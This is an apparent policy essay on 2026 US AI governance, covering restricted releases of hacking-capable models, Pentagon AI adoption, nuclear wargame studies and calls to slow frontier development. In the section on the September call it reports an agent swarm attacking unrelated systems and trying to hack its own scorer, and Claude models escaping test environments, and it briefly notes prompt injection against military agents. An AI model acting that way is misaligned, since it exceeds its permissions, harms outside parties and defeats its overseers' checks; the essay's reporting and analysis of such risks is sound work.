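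*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had scheduled the general release for 9 July. A White House official told Axios that the company had never needed permission. OpenAI also called the arrangement voluntary, but a company would find it hard to refuse such a request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best model offline.

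Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out compulsory licences, but ten days later his Commerce Secretary imposed one. The administration was evidently willing to put security before speed when a model's hacking ability alarmed it, even though it kept describing AI as a race with China. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and OpenAI's customers outside the preview waited 13 days after it began. These delays were short compared with America's lead over China of roughly four to nine months.

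### How quickly other models caught up

Mythos Preview's advantage over other American models lasted less than a month. At the end of April, AISI reported results from a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. GPT-5.5 was already generally available, according to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). No one was defending the simulated network, so neither result shows that a model could break into a well-defended company.

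Chinese models took longer. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched American models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On full simulated attacks, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. According to NIST, Kimi K3, released in mid-July, reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The Decoder reported that in another test, Kimi K3 produced no full exploits in 41 tasks, while the leading American models produced 20.

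A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have a 65% chance of at least one success, though in a real network the failures might alert the defenders. An open-weight model could sometimes carry out the attack a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to match Mythos within six to 12 months and warned that some might release such models without safeguards.

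### How much time defenders needed

The head start was long enough for organisations like Mozilla that could use the model at once and repair their own code, but too short for most open-source projects. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing it. If the maintainer finishes a patch sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 more days so that people can install it. A maintainer who heard about a flaw in early April could therefore follow normal practice and not finish a patch until early July. By then GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were both on sale, and Kimi K3 was about to appear.

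A longer delay would have helped these projects only a little. At the pace of May to November, another three months would have produced about 290 patches, while roughly 4,450 reported flaws were still open in November. Paying more maintainers and testing patches automatically would probably have helped more. Anthropic has worked with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers handle reports, and many of its partners use Mythos to write patches as well as find flaws.

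Patching faster is also risky, because a hurried patch can break software that people are using. Anthropic advised organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them, which increases that risk but is sensible if attackers could soon exploit the flaws.

A series of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 drew attention to this danger. They hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) cautioned against blaming AI for them all. The companies and the government had found no sign of a cyberattack or a common cause, and Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its failure. However, the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that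 AI had found. The outages are weak evidence about AI in general, but the NSA's shows that hurried patching can disrupt even an agency that specialises in computer security.

### What waiting cost Anthropic and the United States

For about two months Anthropic couldn't sell its best model to most customers, while OpenAI sold one that was almost as good at hacking. Anthropic must have lost some revenue, but it's hard to tell how much because it kept selling and improving its Opus models. The delay doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to its position, since Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first among all models in November.

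The shutdown in June may have hurt American sales more than the planned delay in spring, because a foreign business that has already built its product on Fable 5 can't easily plan for losing it on a Friday evening, whereas customers can plan around a model that isn't on sale yet. After June such a business had a good reason to keep a substitute ready, and a Chinese open-weight model has the advantage that no government can withdraw it from people who have downloaded it. If winning means having the world run on American technology, sudden and unexplained restrictions are worse than slow releases.

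There is little sign that waiting narrowed the lead over China. Anthropic kept developing models, and had Mythos 5 ready two months after announcing Mythos Preview. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Open-weight models did get closer on short hacking tasks, where they were six to ten months behind in 2025 and four or five months behind in 2026. But the American models in that comparison came out before Mythos Preview, so the staged release of Mythos Preview can't explain the change.

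Restricting Mythos may have protected the American lead in hacking. Chinese labs that collect answers from public models couldn't easily collect them from Mythos, and Fable's classifiers block many of the answers that would teach a model to hack. American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Fable 5's answers, yet Kimi K3 remained much weaker at hacking than at most other tasks. The restriction and the classifiers may explain that weakness, but Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking.

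### Organisations and allies without access

A restricted release protects those chosen to take part and makes others wait. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but in June it had about 200 partners. Patches to shared software such as Firefox or Linux protect everyone who installs them, so a small group can help billions of people. But the partners don't check the software that a hospital or a town's water company wrote for itself. Those organisations can use public models, which find many ordinary flaws but miss some subtler ones.

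American allies have more reason to complain. The June expansion included organisations in more than 15 countries, but when Mythos 5 returned later that month, only American organisations received it at first. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to American organisations in September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide. A British bank and an American one face many of the same attackers, and a break-in at either could spread to the other. Leaving allies out also weakens the case for an alliance built on American AI, one of the aims of the White House's Action Plan.

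The objection that staged release favours large firms is partly right. The first partners included several of the world's richest companies, and they could improve their products with a model that smaller competitors weren't allowed to buy. Anthropic had a reason to choose them, since flaws in their software endanger the most people. By November Anthropic was letting any security team apply, which made access fairer, and the price had fallen by two-thirds. Smaller companies had less protection when the White House chose OpenAI's customers in June, because they couldn't see the requirements or show that they met them.

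## The Pentagon's push for fast military use and its dispute with Anthropic

In June 2026, while the US government was restricting new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Pentagon was trying to get new models to its own staff faster. It was following a 9 January memorandum by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

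In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. Hegseth didn't define the word, but he used it in a passage about deploying AI, so he probably meant something similar. He gave no estimate of either risk and ranked them the same way for all tasks, though which is greater surely depends on the task. A chatbot that drafts a poor travel report wastes a few minutes of someone's time, so it would be silly to wait a year for a perfect one. But a month of extra testing seems worthwhile for a system that picks out targets, because people die if it picks the wrong one.

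### Orders and deadlines

Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". They include a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, better battle simulations, AI agents for planning and targeting, and GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial models. His main deadlines were:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each service and command names at least three more AI projects to speed up | 30 days |
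| The newest models reach military users | 30 days after public release |
| New AI contracts allow "any lawful use" | 180 days |
| Each of the seven projects gives a first demonstration | Six months |

He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. His list of "blockers" to remove included testing and certification. Future funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and how much it helped their missions. Measuring usage has the same weakness as China's targets for AI agents, because a commander can raise usage without achieving anything.

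### What the armed forces were using by late 2026

Pentagon personnel adopted generative AI quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil and about half a million used generative AI almost every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 80,000 had used such tools when Trump returned to office. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure a day later, so Mazol's may have been out of date.

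Getting new suppliers onto the site took longer than Hegseth's 30 days. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined at the end of August after months of security testing. A first approval should take longer than an update, so this doesn't mean the 30-day target has failed.

The most important system in combat is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find and choose targets. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In late June, two weeks before the six-month deadline, the Pentagon launched Agent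 Network, whose AI agents search intelligence continuously and offer commanders options within seconds (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*).

Hegseth's plan for drones will take longer. In September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations. Congress would have to authorise the command, though the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it didn't.

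A shortage of chips may hold the Pentagon back more than a shortage of new models. Mazol said the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and it has asked Congress to pay for secure ones. Stanley wants staff to use smaller models when they are good enough.

### China's plans and difficulties

China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that war would become "intelligentised", with AI involved in most of what armed forces do. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) aims to finish modernising by 2035 and to be a world-class force by mid-century. American defence officials say the PLA wants to use data and AI to find the weak points in an enemy's networks and strike them quickly.

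The PLA has had trouble putting this into practice. CNAS blamed energy use and slow responses, and Chinese defence experts have complained in journals about poor data, unreliable networks and the difficulty of trusting AI in battle. The PLA also hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Hegseth says two decades of combat data give the US an advantage that no other military can copy.

China publishes little about what AI its military units use, so outsiders could easily overestimate or underestimate that use. The public evidence suggests the United States is ahead in using AI for intelligence and targeting. China has a clearer advantage in making drones, since its companies produce most of the world's small commercial ones. The United States would need more factories to match that production, and updating its military's chatbots every month wouldn't help.

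### The military case for speed

In combat, the side that finds its target and decides first can strike before the other side moves or fires. A mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for only minutes. If software can match a satellite image with a radio signal in one minute instead of 30, the time saved may determine whether the launcher survives.

Armed forces also learn by using new tools. Stanley said that units receiving Maven's algorithms had rebuilt their procedures around them, which laboratory engineers could hardly have done for them. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's research, thinks the department has long used too little AI.

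According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, officials also see delay as a threat to deterrence. Chinese leaders have less reason to order an attack on Taiwan if they expect American forces to respond quickly and accurately.

These are good reasons to field working systems soon, but quick decisions don't win a long war by themselves, and finding targets faster also uses up missiles faster. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, which would add up to about 62,000 in a 180-day war. Stanley doubted that the Pentagon had the supply chains for fighting on that scale, and said it was good at tactical uses of AI but not at linking them to logistics and purchasing.

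### How haste can backfire

Testing is one of the main ways an army finds out whether a system works. Stanley and Mazol gave no error rate for Maven, but if even 1% of the 13,000 targets had been mistakes, American forces would have struck 130 wrong places.

Human checks should catch many errors, but people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

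Checking also takes time. A pace of 340 targets a day works out to about one every four minutes, day and night. Many officers work in parallel, so each has longer per target, but an agent that generates options within seconds can easily produce more than they can examine. Commanders then have to hire more checkers, check less carefully or give up some of the speed.

Outsiders also need to know who is responsible when something goes wrong. In November the Pentagon's AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office on Trump's orders, listed only two leaders on its website, and spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven programme, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

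AI agents give enemies something new to attack. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army official worried that vulnerable agents "roaming around" military networks would leave the Army exposed. An attacker might, for example, hide instructions in a document that an agent reads. If millions of people rely on the same few models, one such trick could work in many places at once.

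The gravest danger is that fighting could escalate faster than leaders can follow. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and correctly reported a false alarm. He had only minutes to decide, and a system designed to respond faster might have left him no time to think. The security dilemma also applies here, because if American forces cut their response time, Chinese commanders may feel that they must hand more decisions to machines too.

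### Nuclear wargames with language models

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model could still influence such a decision by summarising intelligence or drafting options. Researchers have therefore tested how models behave in imaginary crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

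| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The last column exaggerates GPT-5.2's aggression. To imitate accidents, Payne's program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. This caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme nuclear steps. Only Gemini started an all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

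GPT-5.2 became much more dangerous under time pressure, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This result is the most relevant to haste, but it comes from only a few games, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines. Payne's experiment also had no human players for comparison, and a model that treats the exercise as a contest to win may have little reason to concede.

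*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and simpler test. The researchers gave eight American and Chinese models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times with the answer options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 escalation scenarios, models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

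Each model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers from Baidu's ERNIE and 23% from Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models, so the results don't show that Chinese models are more aggressive as a group. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

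The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite.

Nuclear use was far more common in Payne's games partly because players had many chances to use the weapons in each game. A player with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in 28% of games lasting 16 turns, which was about the average length. Payne's rates were much higher, so the rivalry, the storylines or the models' roles as leaders must have mattered too.

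Earlier experiments also found that language models tend to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which models played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. None of the models calmed the crisis. In a 2024 US–China wargame, models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

All these tests used general-purpose models with short instructions, and newer models have since replaced those used in both 2026 tests. A military system with its own data, rules and human staff might behave better or worse. The experiments don't predict what Maven or Agent Network would do, but they are a strong reason to test each system repeatedly before commanders rely on it in a crisis.

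### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then disagreed about its terms, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval, or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, as Hegseth's January memorandum required.

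Dario Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democracy. Officials replied that the law already limits what the armed forces can do, and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. That principle is reasonable, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But the law allows some of what Anthropic feared. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't ban such weapons. The department can also change the directive, because it is a policy and not a law.

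After talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such labels are meant mainly for suppliers that could help an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems. The label on Anthropic restricts the armed forces' use of Claude and stops contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The government relied on two laws to impose the label, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts.

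In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the judge considered the designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough reason to think that building Claude further into its systems created a security risk covered by the law.

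The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk. A company that trains and updates a model could make it refuse certain requests, perhaps during an operation. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a commentary favourable to Hegseth, similarly argues that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. But Google, OpenAI and xAI also train and update the models they supply, so the same worry applies to them unless their contracts or technical controls prevent such interference.

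On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that the Pentagon had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

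### Whether the penalty helps America

The designation has some military benefits. Commanders don't have to worry that Claude will refuse a lawful order, and other suppliers know that the Pentagon won't negotiate over limits on lawful use. The loss of capability may be modest, since GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and the best models from OpenAI and Google are close behind Anthropic's.

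Hegseth had told his department to use the "latest and greatest" models, but it has cut off its own access to the top-ranked one. Losing Anthropic as a supplier also leaves the Pentagon with fewer alternatives if another model fails or its price rises. The Pentagon evidently cared more about controlling how it uses AI than about having the best model quickly.

The effect on other companies could harm the military more than losing Claude. Hegseth's strategy depends on private companies offering their newest technology to the armed forces. A company that expects punishment for setting conditions may agree to everything, or it may avoid military work. It may also be slower to admit that its model is unreliable for a particular use, which commanders need to know. Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse their government, but if the United States copied that, it would give up one of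 the reasons Americans give for wanting democracies to lead.

The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from Anthropic's competitors. Officials can answer that Claude would still have been in contractors' products, where the same worry about interference applied. The Pentagon could have addressed that worry by requiring every supplier to provide a fixed copy of its model, which the Pentagon would run on its own computers and the supplier couldn't alter remotely. Each update would then need a new check, which might take longer than 30 days. That would slow the Pentagon down a little, but it would protect commanders from interference by any supplier, including those that accepted Hegseth's terms.

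## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to limit how fast they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. He still wanted democracies to stay ahead of China, so his plan depends on how much of its lead America can give up and still be ahead.

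### What led to the call

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down later, since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It didn't call for a slowdown yet. The tools would help most if the race is a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma countries would need penalties as well.

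By September Amodei thought the option to slow down was no longer enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The best outside evidence for this came two months later from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help explained much of the change, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is a large acceleration, but far from the runaway process people usually mean by recursive self-improvement.

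Amodei's other reason was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models. In his account, which cites an investigation by METR, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The swarm also tried to hack the system that was scoring its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

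That forecast is a guess about how fast agents will improve. The incident is better evidence of a problem that already exists, because other companies have had similar failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed an incident too.

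Jacob Coxon brought the argument to the public on 8 September, when he resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years training models at the two companies. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) traces the week's debate to Coxon's announcement.

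### Three steps and their supporters

Amodei's plan begins with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

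The steps don't have to happen in order, but the later ones depend on the first. A company can't tell from outside whether a rival has slowed down or is just keeping its new models secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy can make pacing collapse. An evaluator working in the rival's office could report on its progress.

Calls for a pause date back to 2023, when Amodei thought they made little sense. The models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine and try to correct. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

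The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call within a day, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, according to Parekh. Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He added that companies didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before improving safety, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. Others can check whether a company has let evaluators in, but agreeing that the industry should slow down commits it to very little until somebody sets a limit.

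### How much of a lead a country can spend

Amodei had explained his reasoning for the plan in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. He accepted that China would overtake America if America simply slowed down, but argued that with a two-year lead, America might spend six months making its AI safe and still be ahead. Export controls would create that lead by slowing China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions.

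How long America can slow down depends on China's pace as well as the size of America's lead. Suppose America is eight months ahead and wants to stay at least three months ahead, so it can give up five. If it develops AI at half its normal pace while China advances at America's normal pace, the gap closes by half a month every month, and America can keep this up for ten months. In that time it makes five months of normal progress, so its safety researchers get five extra months.

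In general, a country with a lead of *L* months and a reserve of *R* can go slowly for

(*L* − *R*) / (*b* − *a*) months,

where *a* is its own pace and *b* is its rival's, both as a fraction of its normal pace. With *L* = 8, *R* = 3 and *a* = 0.5, the results are:

| China's pace | Time America can spend at half pace | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (China speeds up) | 5 months | 2.5 months |
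| 1 (China keeps its pace) | 10 months | 5 months |
| 0.8 (export controls slow China) | 17 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 (China slows down too) | No limit | No limit |

If China speeds up by half, America gets only half as much extra time, and China would be catching up even if America hadn't slowed down. If export controls cut China's pace by a fifth, America gets about three months more than if China kept its pace. An agreement under which China also slowed would help far more than export controls, because the gap would stop closing.

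The riskiest assumption in the example is the size of the lead. Estimates for late 2026 range from about four to nine months. If the lead were actually four months, America could give up only one month of it before reaching its reserve, and a government that believed the lead was eight months would keep slowing down for much too long.

None of these gains from acting alone amounts to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. To delay by 12 months while China kept its pace, and still be three months ahead, America would need a 15-month lead. Anthropic hopes tighter export controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but nobody has a 15-month lead now. The present lead allows a few months of extra testing, while a longer delay would depend on slowing China or reaching an agreement with it.

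The calculation may still overstate how much America would lose by slowing down, because China's pace partly depends on America's. If American companies release fewer new models, Chinese companies have fewer to distil and fewer new ideas to imitate.

Amodei also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" might sacrifice little strategic advantage and make AI much safer. He compares a speed limit agreed with China to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. The argument is good if both countries accept the limit. If only one does, the advantage it loses depends on how long the limit lasts, as the table shows.

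### What the plan leaves free to continue

Amodei's plan limits the development of new models but not the use of existing ones. American hospitals, factories, offices and armed forces could go on adopting AI as fast as they liked. Companies could use the chips they didn't need for training to serve customers. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries grow powerful by spreading technology through their economies, America could slow frontier development and lose little, since most businesses are still learning to use earlier models.

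A slowdown would hurt more where winning depends on having the strongest model. A company selling to software developers might lose customers to a rival with a slightly better model, and cyber defenders would wait longer for better tools. Safety tests could also delay some releases, though buyers might be more willing to adopt models that passed.

Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to ABC News that America should judge AI as it judges airlines, by whether they run on time and go years without a crash. An airline that arrived first but sometimes crashed would soon lose its passengers. The comparison fits chatbots and office software better than weapons, because having a weapon before an enemy does may matter a great deal.

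### Objections from Washington and Nvidia

The Trump administration didn't want to slow down and cede America's edge to China. According to Parekh, Washington called the idea a hoax. The strongest argument for the administration's position is that nobody knows exactly how large the edge is or whether America could recover it once lost. That uncertainty is a reason to keep some of the lead in reserve and watch China's progress closely, but it doesn't follow that America can't give up any of it. Even the administration had asked companies in June for up to 30 days with a model before release.

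Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay. Nvidia would probably lose sales if companies trained models more slowly. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rules it proposes, and several critics think that interest explains the rules better than the company's concern for safety does.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Whether slowing down favours the leader depends on the kind of limit. If every company must halve its pace, the leader stays in front. If no company may build a model above some level of ability until it has better safeguards, the leader reaches that level first and the others can catch up while it waits. Amodei's later proposals are mostly of the second kind. Compulsory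 tests and audits do favour Anthropic over smaller companies, because they cost a small company a larger share of its money and Anthropic already does many of them.

Karpf has a better objection to the evaluators: the company that invites them can also tell them to leave. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Anthropic also pays its own staff far more than a nonprofit can, so an evaluator who does well may hope for a job there. Karpf thinks the arrangement could end up like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. METR's November estimate shows that evaluators can still tell the public something useful. But to stop a company from doing something profitable, they will probably need legal powers and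 money from another source.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Amodei's case for staying ahead assumes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls this assumption "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but asks which abilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't obviously lead to military domination, which also takes factories, energy, engineers and allies. And if AI became powerful enough to make those unimportant, Americans might not be able to control it either.

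This complaint is fair, and it applies to advocates of speed at least as much as to Amodei. If a small Chinese lead would do little harm, America can keep less of its own lead in reserve and use more of it for safety. With no reserve, the country in the example could gain eight months instead of five. But the complaint also weakens the case for export controls, which Amodei wants to keep while America negotiates with China.

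He could reply that the danger is uncertain but too serious to ignore. A government doesn't need proof that a rival would misuse a powerful weapon before trying to stay ahead of that rival. This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, where better models already find more ways to break into computers, but it is weaker as an argument for leading in everything.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

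- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking systems it shouldn't enter.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

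The accord adopts a version of Amodei's first step, although an outside auditor may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. It also covers training, which matters because the known escapes happened during tests, not after release. But it doesn't limit speed or penalize a company that breaks it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

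Both sides could claim some success. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and its text leaves room for later laws. David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility without such laws. Huang also signed, and said that safety was how companies earn trust. This didn't require him to change his mind about slowing down, since the accord doesn't limit how fast a company can develop AI.

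The New York Times reported the same day, as Basu noted, that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers, and that executives had dismissed those concerns. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger, but needed someone with the power to make executives listen. The accord relies on board committees for this, but a committee will help only if it is willing to delay a product.

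### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had begun to slow down by itself. Several separate decisions became mixed up in the news. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for example, applied the six-week delay to the public release of a model, but the delay was to *pretraining*, the initial stage of building the next one. Anthropic's pause on releases was a different decision, with no fixed end. The changes were:

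| Activity | What Anthropic did | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next frontier model | Postponed the start from November | Until January at least |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it, pushing back some launches | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Delayed it during further tests | No date given |
| Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Began a trial waiting period | 14 days after training |
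| Selling its existing models | No change | |

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms that customers kept access to the models already on sale. Anthropic therefore slowed development and held back some releases, but did nothing to slow the use of AI in the economy. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January.

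Anthropic used the time partly to make its weights harder to steal. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models. By making theft harder, this part of the pause could help preserve the American lead as well as make AI safer.

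A six-week delay is 15% to 35% of an American lead of four to nine months. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, it also loses about as much progress as it would have made in 12 weeks then. But America's lead depends on whichever American company is ahead, so Anthropic's delay doesn't reduce the lead if OpenAI or Google keeps going. In that case, Anthropic bears most of the loss. Amodei pointed out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

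Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show what the delay will cost, but the rise at least weakens the claim that shareholders always punish a company for caution.

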